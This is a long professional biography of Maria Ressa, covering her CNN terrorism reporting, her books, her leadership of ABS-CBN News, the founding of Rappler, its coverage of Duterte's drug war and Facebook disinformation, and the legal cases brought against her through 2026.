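# Maria Ressa: a professional biography

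## Education and reporting for CNN, 1973 to 2005

Maria Ressa is a Filipino and American journalist who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize with the Russian editor Dmitry Muratov. Students of the press follow her career because she traced how terrorist networks spread through Southeast Asia, later used similar methods to study political lies on social media, and then had to defend Rappler in court against the government it covered.

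Ressa was born in Manila in October 1963. Her father died when she was a year old, and she stayed with his family while her mother lived in the United States. She recalled in the South China Morning Post's *Maria Ressa, Duterte critic and ‘guardian of the truth’* that her mother came back with a new husband, "essentially kidnapped" her and her sister from school, and landed with them in New York on 5 December 1973. The family settled in Toms River, New Jersey.

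They had left a country under martial law, which Ferdinand Marcos, president since 1965, had imposed in 1972. His government closed independent newspapers and broadcasters, including the network ABS-CBN, and most of what Filipinos could read or watch came from the state or his associates. According to *On the front line of the battle for facts with Maria Ressa* (2022), an interview by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the regime had thousands of people tortured, murdered or jailed without due process.

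### Princeton and the Fulbright year

Ressa entered Princeton University as a premed student, following her parents' wishes. She said in an interview for a Manila newspaper that the competition among premeds put her off medicine (Lara, 2003, *Maria Ressa*). She switched to English and graduated with honors in 1986, with certificates (roughly, minors) in theater and dance.

Ressa's senior thesis was a play, which Princetoniana Museum's *Maria Ressa '86* lists as "Sagittarius" (77 pages). In the play, a mother and a grandmother fight over a child. The child stands for the Filipino, the grandmother for Marcos, and the mother for Aquino, the name of the family that led the opposition to him. Ressa has said that the plot was also the story of her own childhood. She and her fellow students staged the play at Princeton and took it to the Edinburgh Fringe festival.

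In February 1986, during Ressa's last year at college, Marcos declared himself the winner of an election against Corazon Aquino that most observers thought he had stolen. Part of the army mutinied, and huge crowds filled a Manila highway to shield the mutineers from loyal troops. After four days Marcos fled to Hawaii and Aquino took office. Filipinos call these events the People Power Revolution.

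Ressa had applied to law school and had job offers, but she instead took a Fulbright fellowship, a United States government grant for study abroad, to study political theater at the University of the Philippines. Her motive was partly personal. "I wanted someone to pay for me to go home," she said in The Daily Princetonian's *Q&A with Maria Ressa ’86, Filipina journalist* (2019). She worked with PETA, a Manila theater company that had focused on opposing Marcos and, with him gone, was looking for a new identity. The theater somewhat disappointed her because she thought the actors relied on passion and neglected technique.

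Ressa's primary school friend Twink Macaraig was reading the late news at People's Television 4 (PTV 4), the government station that Aquino's supporters had taken from Marcos. Ressa went along to watch, saw the director falling asleep in the control room, and offered to direct the newscast. The station let her. She has often called this an accident. She had not planned on journalism, but she had directed plays, and in quezon.ph's *2023 Philippines Yearbook* she mentions that she had already done television in the United States. *Maria Ressa*, her biography at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA), records that she became PTV 4's director of newscasts and then head of its special projects team.

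Aquino's government meanwhile returned ABS-CBN to its former owners, and the journalist Cheche Lazaro hired Ressa there to direct and produce *Probe*, an investigative magazine programme. When ABS-CBN cancelled the weekly slot, the team took the programme to a rival network, GMA. Lazaro also asked Ressa to fly to the United States to buy a camera and an editing deck, and they used this equipment to set up their own company, Probe Productions, in 1987 or 1988. *Probe* became the country's longest-running investigative news magazine, although colleagues had told the founders that an independent producer could not survive in Philippine television.

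### The CNN bureaus in Manila and Jakarta

The new company needed money, and CNN, the American all-news channel, could offer an equipment contract. Ressa proposed Lazaro as the reporter, with herself as producer, but CNN wanted to deal with one person and chose her. She had never worked on camera, but she had an American accent. According to Yu (2005) in *Life, the news, and Maria Ressa*, the network advised her to wear a suit and make-up and to drink brandy to lower her voice.

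Sources disagree about when Ressa began working for CNN. The Nobel Prize's page *Maria Ressa* dates her time there from 1995, the year she moved to Jakarta. Columbia SIPA and Ressa herself date her first work for the network to 1987, and Yu lists her as Manila bureau chief from 1988.

A bureau chief runs a network's office in a foreign city, choosing stories, leading the local producers and camera crew, cultivating officials who can grant access, and answering to headquarters for money and the crew's safety. Ressa's office was so small that she was also the on-screen reporter. On deadline, she had 15 or 20 minutes to write a script while an editor in Atlanta read it as she typed. The report ran about two minutes and had to explain Philippine politics to people who knew nothing about it, without sounding like an explanation. She missed the response that *Probe* got. She told Lara that its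 viewers reacted at once, while a story for CNN "goes into a black hole".

In 1995 Philippine police broke up a cell that was plotting to kill the Pope and blow up American airliners on flights from Asia. Ressa was among the journalists who covered the story from Manila. It took on new meaning later because police had also found traces of a plan to hijack airliners and fly them into buildings, which no journalist had thought credible enough to report.

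That same year she opened CNN's Jakarta bureau, from which she covered Indonesia and its neighbours. Suharto, the general who had ruled Indonesia since the 1960s, resigned in May 1998 after the 1997 Asian financial crisis wrecked the economy and set off mass student protests. The Globalist's *Maria Ressa* names her as CNN's lead reporter on his fall, the upheaval in East Timor in 1999 and the removal of the Philippine president Joseph Estrada in 2001. She came to see a pattern in countries emerging from one-man rule, whose politics, she said, swung like a released pendulum, often violently.

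Ressa's work in East Timor shows what the job involved. Indonesia had occupied the former Portuguese colony since 1975. When its people voted for independence in August 1999, militias backed by the Indonesian army took revenge. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 1999* reports that the campaign destroyed most of the territory's buildings in September. Ressa had watched about six weeks of the violence and wanted to go back. CNN was considering sending people from Australia, but she suggested flying to the Indonesian half of the island and driving for ten and a half hours. Because her cameraman had three children, she asked the crew to vote on the plan.

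She hoped to join a military convoy to make the drive safer. The commander kept postponing their meeting, then met the crew in the basement of a seedy bar, where they sang karaoke with him late into the evening. He was willing to escort them only part of the way, so they went alone. They camped and lived on instant noodles for two weeks. The reporting won her an international journalism award from the School of Advanced International Studies in Washington in 2000.

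### *Seeds of Terror*

Terrorism gradually became her main subject. In 2000 a bomb wrecked the Philippine ambassador's car in Jakarta, a block from her office, and she arrived as rescuers were lifting him out alive. Investigators told her that the trigger was characteristic of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), the largest Muslim separatist group in the Philippines. They also gave her a sketch of a suspect. When she looked at it again after a later arrest, she recognised Fathur Rohman al-Ghozi, a bomb-maker who trained MILF fighters and belonged to Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant network based in Indonesia.

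In *Updates on Asia's War on Terror*, a talk in Manila, Ressa (2005) described watching the second plane hit on 11 September 2001 and remembering the 1995 plan that nobody had reported. She filed that story within a week. The FBI denied having received the information from Manila, but later reversed itself.

CNN obtained hundreds of videotapes in Afghanistan that experts believed were Osama bin Laden's collection, and asked Ressa to look through them for faces from the region she covered. On one tape she heard her own voice, and she concluded that someone in al-Qaeda had recorded her 1995 reports to learn what the authorities knew. Another tape used scenes from West Kalimantan, in Indonesian Borneo, where she had seen Dayak gangs behead Madurese settlers. She knew the conflict as a fight over land and livelihoods, but because the Dayaks were Christian and the Madurese Muslim, the tape could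 present it as an atrocity by infidels against Muslims.

This last discovery contains much of the argument of *Seeds of Terror*, which Ressa published in December 2003. In her account, al-Qaeda came to Southeast Asia in 1988, when bin Laden's brother-in-law Mohammed Jamal Khalifa began founding charities in the Philippines that could move money. Expert operatives followed, including Ramzi Yousef, who had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and Khalid Shaikh Mohammed, who later planned the attacks of 2001. After police broke up their cell in 1995, al-Qaeda stopped relying on foreigners and recruited local movements that already opposed their governments. It offered them training and money, and recast each local grievance as part of one global war.

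Jemaah Islamiyah was the main go-between in this account. Ressa follows its members from a failed plan to attack American soldiers in Singapore to the October 2002 nightclub bombings in Bali, which killed 202 people. She also argues that the United States and its allies made matters worse because they were ignorant and reluctant to share what they knew.

Ressa built the case on interviews and her own years of coverage, but mostly on intelligence files from several Asian countries, Canada and the United States, and on hundreds of interrogation reports. She had kept a database while reporting for CNN and wrote the text in three months. She did not pay for access. In 2000, when the Abu Sayyaf, a Philippine kidnapping and bombing group, charged foreign reporters to enter the camp where it held hostages, she declined because she believed payment put the next reporters in more danger.

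When Lara asked how she could tell that a source was lying, Ressa said she compared information from different governments. If Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines each had information that contradicted the cleric Abu Bakar Ba'asyir, whom she called the Asian Osama bin Laden, she counted them as three independent sources against him. This test is reasonable but weaker than it sounds, because prisoners have reasons to tell interrogators what the interrogators expect to hear, and three intelligence services are not independent sources if they rely on the same few prisoners or on each other's files. Few readers could check the documents themselves.

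The MILF made a cruder version of this complaint, sending word to "our friend Maria" that the military was using her. Ressa replied that her material had not come from the Philippine military. She would give intelligence officers a photograph that was already public, but she would never pass one country's secrets to another. Three countries approached her about leaving journalism to work for them, and she turned them all down.

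Reviewers liked *Seeds of Terror*. Publishers Weekly called it one of the best primers on the subject and counted Ressa's access to documents as a strength. The terrorism researcher Rohan Gunaratna praised her as an unofficial keeper of history in a region where retiring officials take their files home, which is a fair point in favour of a book built on such files. In Manila, Glenda Gloria (2004) titled her review *The book of our generation*. Gloria was a colleague in a small profession and later co-founded Rappler with Ressa, so her praise counts for less as an outside judgment.

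Some academic specialists distrusted the picture of Southeast Asia as a region under siege. In *The Islamist threat in Southeast Asia* (2007), the political scientist John Sidel called this picture "highly overdrawn" and found that Islamist forces were losing ground in politics. Sidel (2008) later complained that coverage described events and neglected causes, and he read the bombings as a sign of frustration among groups whose influence was shrinking. Hamilton Hart (2009) noted that even the best-funded intelligence agencies often fail to predict terrorist attacks, but acknowledged that a standard database showed a very sharp rise in incidents in the region after 1998.

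These scholars were arguing with a body of reporting and commentary, and their objections apply only partly to Ressa's book. She did offer a cause, outsiders exploiting local grievances, but she was imprecise about how much the outsiders controlled. She told Lara that every major al-Qaeda attack since 1993 had "a connection" to Southeast Asia, which could mean anything from command to a stopover. In her 2005 talk, she said that asking whether Jemaah Islamiyah was really an arm of al-Qaeda was like asking whether she was American or Filipino, and she called the question of separate leaderships academic. That question was central to Sidel's side of the argument, because a movement that acts in response to its own failures at home will not end when its foreign patron does.

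Later evidence supports Ressa's account of the links. The MILF had told her it had no ties with al-Qaeda. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites an estimate that 30 to 40 Jemaah Islamiyah members were still working with the MILF in 2009, and says that the MILF ended its ties with other insurgents under a peace treaty in 2014. This confirms the alliance with Jemaah Islamiyah, but not direction by al-Qaeda. Her expectation of a long war was only partly borne out. Jemaah Islamiyah lasted another two decades, but RSIS's *Southeast Asia’s Threat Environment in 2024* (2024) reports that it renounced terrorism and disbanded that year, and that insurgent violence in the southern Philippines had fallen sharply. The paper credits police and community groups with containing a serious threat, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the threat had never been serious.

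By the time the book appeared, Ressa was tiring of the reporting behind it. She spent about 80 days a year in her Jakarta apartment and had begun to find breaking news shallow. In 2001 she had taught a semester course on politics and the press at Princeton, which persuaded her that she did not want to live in the United States. She had given herself until the age of 40 to decide where home was, and she chose the Philippines. She had already left Jakarta and was on holiday with her parents south of Manila when the Indian Ocean tsunami struck on 26 December 2004. CNN called her, and Yu reports that she wanted to go but stayed because she did not want to miss her first day at ABS-CBN.

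## Running ABS-CBN News and founding Rappler, 2005 to 2016

After running an office of a few people at CNN, Ressa took over the largest news organisation in the Philippines, ABS-CBN News, as senior vice president responsible for about a thousand journalists in television, radio and online news. *Ressa Resigns as ABS CBN News VP*, by the Center for Media Freedom and Responsibility (CMFR), dates her start to 2004, while Rappler gives 2005. She probably accepted the job in 2004 and began work in the first days of 2005, since her last contract expired on 3 January 2011 and she counted her time there as six years.

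She started with the newsroom's ethics. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, her memoir describes a culture of patronage in which the rules depended on who was involved. She produced a standards and ethics manual with Luchi Cruz-Valdez, who ran current affairs, and Charie Villa, who ran newsgathering. Rappler, her own company, says in its biography of her that she also simplified how the division worked and helped raise its gross profit rate from 54% to 70%.

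Enforcing the manual caused trouble. In 2007 an employee named Fernando Aboga demanded more than two million pesos in damages from Ressa and Villa after the network suspended him for 30 days over a bribery allegation. He told Jaymalin (2007, *ABS-CBN execs face P2-M damage suit*) that nobody had informed him of a formal charge. The network replied that it was investigating possible breaches of its code. A year later Cruz-Valdez herself resigned while a company committee was weighing news executives' accusations of rule-breaking against one another. Villanueva (2008, *Valdez resigns from ABS-CBN*) reported a bitter fight between her and one of the other two women at the top of the division, but did not say which.

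Ressa's other big change was to involve viewers in the reporting. For the 2007 elections, ABS-CBN launched "Boto Mo, iPatrol Mo" (roughly, "patrol your vote"), which asked people to report incidents by text message and later through social networks. Viewers could report from polling stations where the network had no crew, since by then there was usually a voter with a phone. After the 2010 election, the network continued the scheme as "Bayan Mo, iPatrol Mo" ("patrol your country") and extended it to local problems. By 2013 it was running workshops for voters and amateur reporters. Paglicawan (2013), in *ABS-CBN’s citizen journalism arm “Bayan Mo iPatrol Mo” (BMPM)*, called the scheme the largest of its kind in the country.

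Critics accused the division of favouring Benigno Aquino III, who won the presidency in 2010, because his mother's government had returned ABS-CBN to its owners. In *ABS-CBN News Head Maria Ressa denies accusations of bias* (Ching, 2010), Ressa said that CMFR had monitored the election coverage and found no bias. Aquino himself complained that only ABS-CBN had carried a bogus story that he had been a psychiatric patient. Carrying that story is hard to reconcile with favouring him, though it also suggests that the network checked the story poorly.

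### The 2008 abduction and *From Bin Laden to Facebook*

On 8 June 2008 Abu Sayyaf gunmen seized an ABS-CBN team in Sulu, an island province in the far south: the news anchor Ces Drilon, the cameraman Jimmy Encarnacion, his assistant Angelo Valderama and Octavio Dinampo, a professor guiding them. Drilon had gone to interview an Abu Sayyaf commander. Villa had told her to stay behind and send a camera and written questions with Dinampo, but Dinampo had a jeep waiting and she went with him. The next day the kidnappers made her call Ressa on speakerphone. In *At least P5 M paid Ces* (Lara, 2008), Drilon says she apologised, told Ressa they were being held for ransom and admitted that she had defied Villa.

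Ressa led the crisis team of journalists, relatives and officials. On 11 June the network announced that it would not pay, because a ransom would encourage kidnappers to take more journalists, according to a timeline by GMA News. Ressa had given much the same reason in 2000 for refusing to buy access to an Abu Sayyaf camp. That afternoon the kidnappers learned that Drilon's family had only two million pesos. They tied up the two cameramen and threatened to behead Valderama and make Encarnacion film it.

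The kidnappers released Valderama on 12 June and the others after ten days in captivity. Drilon later confirmed that at least five million pesos were paid for Valderama's release, but she did not say who had paid and would not discuss reports of up to 30 million for the rest. The vice governor of Sulu was negotiating for her family, so the network may have kept to its policy while others paid. Either way, the kidnappers profited, which by the network's reasoning put other reporters in Sulu at greater risk.

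Ressa built her second book around those ten days. She researched it after leaving ABS-CBN, as author-in-residence and senior fellow at the International Centre for Political Violence and Terrorism Research in Singapore, where she lived in 2011. The book came out in Manila in October 2012, on the tenth anniversary of the Bali bombings, and abroad in April 2013 as *From Bin Laden to Facebook*.

The new book dealt with relationships, whereas *Seeds of Terror* had described organisations, their money and their plots. According to Gale's description of the book, a laboratory at the United States Naval Postgraduate School drew its sociograms, diagrams that show people as points and their relationships as lines. Ressa included herself in them. She told Rappler that once you know who is tied to whom, "you can see what flows through those ties". In her account, this was a mixture of ideology and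 emotion that she called "the jihadi virus".

Ressa used the kidnapping as an example of how few steps separated Drilon from bin Laden. Macaraig (2012), reporting on the Manila launch, quoted her as saying that the man who punched Drilon was the son of an Abu Sayyaf subcommander trained by Ramzi Yousef, a nephew of the September 11 planner Khalid Shaikh Mohammed. She also argued that governments had broken up the old organisations but their recruits were still there and still connected. She therefore rejected the term "lone wolves" for attackers without an obvious group behind them. Social media gave such people a new way to spread their views, and she pointed to the son of a Jemaah Islamiyah leader whose Facebook page had more than 54,000 followers.

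A sociogram is good evidence of who knew whom, but weaker evidence that beliefs spread between them, because people also seek out those who already agree with them. The kidnapping is an awkward case for the theory because the captors asked for 20 million pesos, and while a family connection to Yousef had clearly lasted into a second generation, it is less clear that his ideology had. Ressa also overstated the son's reach on Facebook. She cited an estimate that a page reaches up to 86% more people than its followers and concluded that he could reach millions, but 86% more than his 54,000 followers is at most about 100,000 people.

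Reviewers were warmer about the book. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Journalist’s frightening, fascinating ‘Facebook’* praised the research as staggering in scope, though dense, and described the account of Ressa's efforts to free her colleagues as the book's strongest part. President Aquino wrote a recommendation for the jacket, although Ressa had attacked him in print two years before.

### Leaving ABS-CBN

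That attack followed the Manila hostage crisis. On 23 August 2010 Rolando Mendoza, a dismissed police officer, hijacked a tourist bus in the capital. Mendoza and eight passengers from Hong Kong died. Television stations showed the standoff live, and Mendoza had a television on the bus. Police arrested his brother in front of the cameras, and shots came from the bus soon afterwards. ABS-CBN had also interviewed Mendoza but did not air the recording until later.

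Ressa had been among the first to share a link on Twitter to guidelines by Bob Steele, an American specialist in journalism ethics, that advised against live coverage of hostage-takings. A day later she defended the networks for ignoring them. She told Poynter (2010) that the police had set no ground rules and that Filipino viewers expected live pictures and complained without them. Steele answered that people needed to know about the crisis quickly, but hardly instantly. Ressa's defence explains why no network wanted to be the first to cut away, but it does not address the objection that the gunman was watching. The broadcasters' association later fined ABS-CBN and other networks, the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism reported (PCIJ, 2011).

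In a September article for The Wall Street Journal Asia, *Noynoy flunks his first test*, Ressa (2010) attributed the botched rescue to Aquino's habit of rewarding two rival factions instead of choosing between them. He had taken authority over the police from the interior secretary, who belonged to one faction, and given it to a shooting partner from the other. The shooting partner admitted at the hearings that he had no training for hostage situations. Three officials shared the job of speaking for the president, and on the day of the rescue they could not agree on what to say.

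The argument was specific and drew on public testimony. But Ressa was an interested party, since Aquino had first blamed the live coverage and her division had produced some of it. She disclosed her job and mentioned that one of the three spokesmen used to work for her network, but she did not examine what ABS-CBN had broadcast. Several readers of a Manila blog that reprinted the piece made this complaint.

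Senators questioned her about the coverage and a possible conflict of interest, because she still contributed part-time to CNN, which had a video-sharing agreement with ABS-CBN. On 11 October the network released an email in which she told her staff that she would not renew her contract and would go on leave from 15 November. In the full text, included in GMA News' *ABS-CBN News and Current Affairs head Maria Ressa resigns*, she named her successor and urged colleagues to protect their editorial independence, but gave no reason for leaving.

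Some suspected that Aquino had pushed her out over the article, which he denied. *P-Noy on Ressa's resignation from ABS-CBN* (Porcalla, 2010) reports that he told editors taking revenge on critics was not his way, and no published evidence contradicts him. The Philippine Star's *Maria Ressa leaving ABS-CBN* (2010) mentioned unconfirmed reports that she was moving to the rival network TV5, but she went to Singapore.

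The explanation that Ressa left over a dispute about two anchors is better supported. Korina Sanchez had campaigned for her husband, Aquino's running mate, and Noli de Castro had just finished a term as vice president. Ressa said publicly in June 2010 that Sanchez should stay off the anchor's desk for a year, and that she was happy with the anchors she had. After Ressa resigned, ABS-CBN quickly overruled her, announcing that both would return to its main newscast on 8 November, a week before her leave began. In FilAm MegaScene's *Korina, Noli all set to return to ‘TV Patrol’ newscast*, an unnamed source said her departure had cleared the way. The network also had a commercial motive, because it was trailing its rival GMA in the ratings. The disagreement is documented, but whether it made her leave is still a guess.

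### The founding of Rappler

Near the end of 2010, Ressa and the television producer Beth Frondoso began discussing what television would become once audiences could take part in it. Ressa had a similar conversation with Glenda Gloria, who was running ABS-CBN's cable news channel and had co-founded the investigative magazine Newsbreak. They proposed to merge Newsbreak's reporting with video made for the internet and mobile phones. Chay Hofileña, a journalist and teacher, joined them, as did Gemma Mendoza, Marites Vitug of Newsbreak and Cheche Lazaro, Ressa's former partner at Probe.

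None of them had built an internet company, so Ressa looked for people who understood the business. Manny Ayala, a former Probe colleague who had become a media banker, worked on the company's valuation and approached venture capitalists. Raymund Miranda, who was leaving NBCUniversal, knew marketing and sales. Nix Nolledo ran a mobile content company. The start-up money came from Ressa, Newsbreak, Ayala's business incubator Hatchd, and Miranda's company Dolphin Fire. The founders made editorial independence a condition from the start. Gloria (2022) said in *Holding the line* that no businessman could call and ask them to kill a story.

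The staff were mostly young and low-paid. Natashya Gutierrez, a recent graduate in California with no professional experience, wrote to Ressa on Twitter in May 2011 to ask for advice and got a job offer at about the minimum wage. In *Rappler at 10*, Gutierrez (2022) remembers 12 people meeting around Ressa's dining table that August to choose the name, a blend of "rap" and "ripple". They had no website yet, so they published on a Facebook page called Move.PH, where one of Gutierrez's early stories got eight likes. Each reporter got an iPhone 4, learned to film, edit and present alone, and wrote the article while the video uploaded.

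The website opened in January 2012. On the site's first day, the Philippine Daily Inquirer printed a Rappler story reporting that a Manila university had given the chief justice, Renato Corona, a doctorate without the required dissertation. Corona's impeachment trial began within weeks, and Rappler's reporters covered it with their phones.

### Crowds, moods and Facebook

Rappler placed a "mood meter" under each story, where readers could record how it made them feel by choosing from eight answers, ranging from happy and inspired to angry and "don't care". The site displayed the ten stories with the most reactions in the previous 48 hours. An early statement of Rappler's aims, carried on the volunteering site iVolunteer, claimed that feelings determine up to 80% of how people make decisions and that naming an emotion helps them reason, but it cited no study for the figure. The meter gave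 editors instant feedback, but only from readers who chose to click, and it did not measure whether readers understood the story.

Rappler continued the crowdsourcing that ABS-CBN had used in its election work. Its staff held workshops around the country on reporting standards and ethics for people who posted news themselves. In 2013 the company set up Project Agos, an online map where the public, the government and news organisations shared information during disasters. Ressa also used the network mapping from her terrorism research to track conversations on social media. Rappler could sell this tracking to businesses as it tried to depend less on banner advertising.

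Rappler reached its readers through Facebook. A new company could not afford a transmitter or a printing press, but millions of Filipinos were already on Facebook and could share stories with their friends at no cost to Rappler. This made Rappler dependent on Facebook, which could change what those readers saw.

Ressa had political reasons for her enthusiasm. During the hostage controversy, she had said that the Philippines had weak institutions and endemic corruption, and that people took their problems to the media because they trusted little else. If journalists could connect these people to one another, the people might solve some of the problems themselves. When she introduced "Bayan Mo, iPatrol Mo" in June 2010, she said that "everyone talks about change" and that the programme "gives you the ability to do that". In her farewell email that October, she listed the decision "to embrace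 the growth of social media" among her team's achievements. Gloria recalled that activists were still celebrating the Arab Spring, the uprisings of 2011 in which protesters had organised partly through social media.

Ressa knew that the same tools could do harm. In April 2013, while Rappler was growing through Facebook, she told an audience of security officials in Singapore that the platform had become "a source of danger". She meant danger from terrorists and had not yet applied the warning to politicians, although nothing in her theory of networks limited it to extremists. She later said of herself and her colleagues, "We drank the Kool Aid", in an interview published by Poynter (2024).

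The early results encouraged them. According to Rappler's own history, within a year it was among the country's top online news sites, ahead of some that were more than a decade old, but the history gives no audience figure for that period. The Asia Foundation's *The Heady Early Days of Rappler* (2022) puts the average at 40 million page views a month, but that was ten years after the launch, when the site was famous for other reasons. In 2015 Gutierrez, then 27, opened a bureau in Jakarta and hired ten people.

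Rappler lost money as it grew, with revenue of about 139 million pesos and an operating loss of about 38 million in the 2015 financial year. That year its parent company reported investments from two foreign firms, North Base Media and Omidyar Network, through Philippine Depositary Receipts. The Inquirer's *IN THE KNOW* notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission approved both deals.

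## Reporting on Duterte, the court cases and the ICC testimony, 2016 to 2026

In October 2015 Ressa interviewed Rodrigo Duterte, the long-serving mayor of Davao City in the southern Philippines, who was still deciding whether to run for president. He told her on camera that he had killed three people, and he promised to be just as hard on criminals if he won. The admission did him no visible harm, and in May 2016 he won a five-way race with about 39% of the vote. He took office on 30 June and immediately started the war on drugs.

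### Counting the dead

In the first months of Duterte's drug war, the police published running totals of deaths, and Rappler used them to keep a public count, which reached 7,080 by the end of January 2017. Police had killed 2,555 of those people in operations, usually reporting that the suspect had fought back. Unidentified attackers had killed most of the others, whom police filed as "deaths under investigation". Officials objected that many of these were ordinary murders that had nothing to do with drugs. The category did include both kinds of killing, but only the police could have separated them, by solving the cases.

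Rappler's reporters also investigated individual killings. Patricia Evangelista spent nights at crime scenes and later went back to the victims' families. In 2018 she reported that police in Tondo, a poor district of Manila, had used members of a vigilante group to carry out killings. Her evidence came mainly from men who said they belonged to the group, so it could not show how common the arrangement was. But it cast doubt on the distinction between police killings and vigilante killings, which Duterte's lawyers were still making in 2026.

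### The Facebook accounts and the attacks on Ressa

Ressa ran the newsroom that did this work, but her own reporting in 2016 was about Facebook. That October, Rappler published a three-part series on how Duterte's supporters used the platform. Ressa wrote the first two parts, and Chay Hofileña wrote the third.

One of Ressa's examples involved a true story. After a bomb killed more than a dozen people in Davao in September 2016, pages supporting Duterte reposted a Rappler report from March about police catching a man with a bomb in the same city. Readers took it for current news, and it rose quickly in Rappler's own rankings just as Duterte was declaring a state of lawlessness.

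Hofileña described 26 accounts that Rappler judged to be fake. The staff checked the employers and schools that the account holders listed, searched for the source of their photographs and compared their friend lists. The accounts had few friends, often one another, but belonged to many large Facebook groups, where a post can reach people who don't follow its author. Rappler added up the membership of those groups and estimated that the 26 accounts could influence at least three million others.

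The evidence that the accounts were fake is stronger than the estimate of their reach, which counted people once for every group they belonged to, even though only some members of a group see any given post. The series also did not prove who ran the accounts. Facebook partly answered that question for the wider campaign in March 2019, when it removed 200 pages, groups and accounts and said that Nic Gabunada, who had managed Duterte's social media campaign in 2016, had organised the network behind them.

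The response to the series was immediate, and Ressa has said she received up to 90 hateful messages an hour, including threats of rape and murder. Julie Posetti, Diana Maynard and Kalina Bontcheva studied several hundred thousand tweets and Facebook comments about her for *Maria Ressa: Fighting an Onslaught of Online Violence* (2021), and found that about 60% of the abuse attacked her credibility as a journalist and 40% attacked her personally. Posetti also helps lead a coalition that campaigns for Ressa, so she is not neutral, but the volume of abuse is easy to confirm from public posts.

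Duterte himself said in his annual address to Congress in July 2017 that Americans fully owned Rappler, and early in 2018 his office barred its reporter from the presidential palace. By then the government was also investigating the ownership claim.

### The SEC case

The Philippine constitution reserves the mass media for Filipino citizens and companies that Filipinos wholly own and manage. Media companies that want foreign money therefore issue Philippine Depositary Receipts (PDRs). A Filipino holding company keeps the shares and the votes, and the foreign investor buys a security that pays out whatever the shares earn. ABS-CBN and its rival GMA had both used PDRs before Rappler did.

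In its 2015 PDR contract with Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Rappler made an unusual promise not to change its articles of incorporation or by-laws without the PDR holders' approval. The SEC had approved the deal, but in January 2018 it decided that this clause gave a foreigner some control and revoked Rappler's registration, which amounted to an order to close. Rappler appealed and kept publishing.

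The SEC's reading of the clause had some basis, because a veto over by-laws gives an investor influence even if the investor never uses it. The penalty is harder to defend, because Omidyar had already waived the clause, and in February 2018 it gave its PDRs to Rappler's Filipino managers. The Court of Appeals told the SEC to reconsider in light of the gift, but according to Rappler the commission upheld its order in February 2021 and again on 28 June 2022, two days before Duterte's term ended.

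The Court of Appeals reversed the order in July 2024, and the ruling became public in August. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Philippine Supreme Court closes case*, a statement from Ressa's own lawyers, quotes the judges as finding Rappler "wholly owned and managed by Filipinos" and noting that the SEC had found nothing illegal in the issuing of PDRs. The judges also accused the commission of having "plowed through law and jurisprudence" to shut down the company. A year later the same court rejected the SEC's request to reconsider.

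The Supreme Court ended the case on 20 January 2026, although Rappler did not hear of it until 24 March. *Rappler cleared as Supreme Court terminates landmark ownership dispute*, in The Global Filipino Magazine, reports that the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer, had asked for more time to appeal and then withdrew the request, and that the justices declared the matter "closed and terminated". They never ruled on the PDRs, so another media company whose foreign investor still holds a similar veto could face the same argument.

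### The tax and Anti-Dummy cases

In 2018, prosecutors brought tax charges over the same securities. The Bureau of Internal Revenue treated Rappler's parent company, Rappler Holdings, as a dealer that had bought shares cheaply and sold them through PDRs to Omidyar and North Base Media. The bureau alleged that the company had hidden a 2015 gain of 162 million pesos, evading value added tax and about 49 million pesos in income tax.

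The Court of Tax Appeals acquitted Ressa and the company on four charges in January 2023. Manila Bulletin's *CTA affirms 2023 decision in favor of Rappler, Maria Ressa* (2025) explains why the full court upheld the acquittals in February 2025. The court reasoned that a company issuing Philippine depositary receipts keeps the underlying shares, so the company had made no taxable profit from selling them. It also extinguished the civil claim for payment. In September 2023, a different court had acquitted Ressa on the fifth charge, which Inquirer's *Court clears Ressa, Rappler in last tax evasion case* described as the last tax evasion case.

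Even so, Ressa's lawyers wrote in 2026 that she still faced criminal proceedings over alleged tax violations. ICFJ's *Key Case Against Maria Ressa and Rappler Comes to an End* (2026), which carries a statement by the campaign coalition Hold the Line, repeats this but also calls the cyber libel appeal the last case against her. Neither source names a charge or a court. PEN International, a writers' organisation that tracks her cases, counted only the cyber libel appeal as active at the end of 2025, as did The Global Filipino Magazine in spring 2026. Since all five known tax charges ended in acquittal, the lawyers' sentence probably comes from an earlier statement.

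The Anti-Dummy Law punishes Filipinos who act as fronts for foreigners in businesses that the constitution closes to them. Prosecutors in Pasig, the Metro Manila city where Rappler has its office, charged Ressa and the company's directors in March 2019, and police arrested her a few days later. A Pasig court acquitted her on 19 June 2025. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists, the court wrote that the evidence was "grossly insufficient".

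### The cyber libel case

Only one of the 23 legal cases that ICFJ counts against Rappler and its staff produced a conviction. That case began with an article by the researcher Reynaldo Santos Jr, which Rappler published in May 2012 during Chief Justice Corona's impeachment trial. Santos reported that Corona had been using an SUV owned by the businessman Wilfredo Keng. He also cited an intelligence report that linked Keng to human trafficking and drug smuggling.

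Cyber libel was not yet a crime when Rappler published the article. President Aquino signed the Cybercrime Prevention Act in September 2012, and a criminal law cannot apply to earlier acts. But in February 2014 Rappler corrected a misspelling in the article, changing "evation" to "evasion". Prosecutors argued that the corrected page was a new publication, so the new law covered it.

Keng said he discovered the article in 2016. He denied the allegations, obtained a certificate from the government's drug enforcement agency that it held nothing against him, and said Rappler had failed to publish his side despite his requests. He then complained to the National Bureau of Investigation. The bureau's cybercrime division at first considered the complaint too late, but the bureau reversed that position within weeks and sent the case to the justice department. Agents arrested Ressa at Rappler's office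 on 13 February 2019 and held her overnight.

Judge Rainelda Estacio-Montesa of the Manila Regional Trial Court convicted Ressa and Santos in June 2020. She accepted that the 2014 correction was a republication. She ruled that Keng was a private person and that the law therefore presumed malice in defamatory statements about him, and she found that Rappler had offered no proof that it checked the allegations before publishing them. Ressa had not written or edited the article, but the judge held her responsible as executive editor and suggested that Rappler had chosen this title to avoid the liability of an editor-in-chief. The judge also denied that the case threatened press freedom, which in her view did not include the freedom to damage other people's reputations.

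The judge sentenced both defendants to prison terms of six months and one day to six years, and they remained free on bail. In July 2022 the Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and raised the maximum to six years, eight months and 20 days. Keng had filed a second complaint because Ressa had posted an old newspaper story about him on Twitter, but he withdrew it in 2021.

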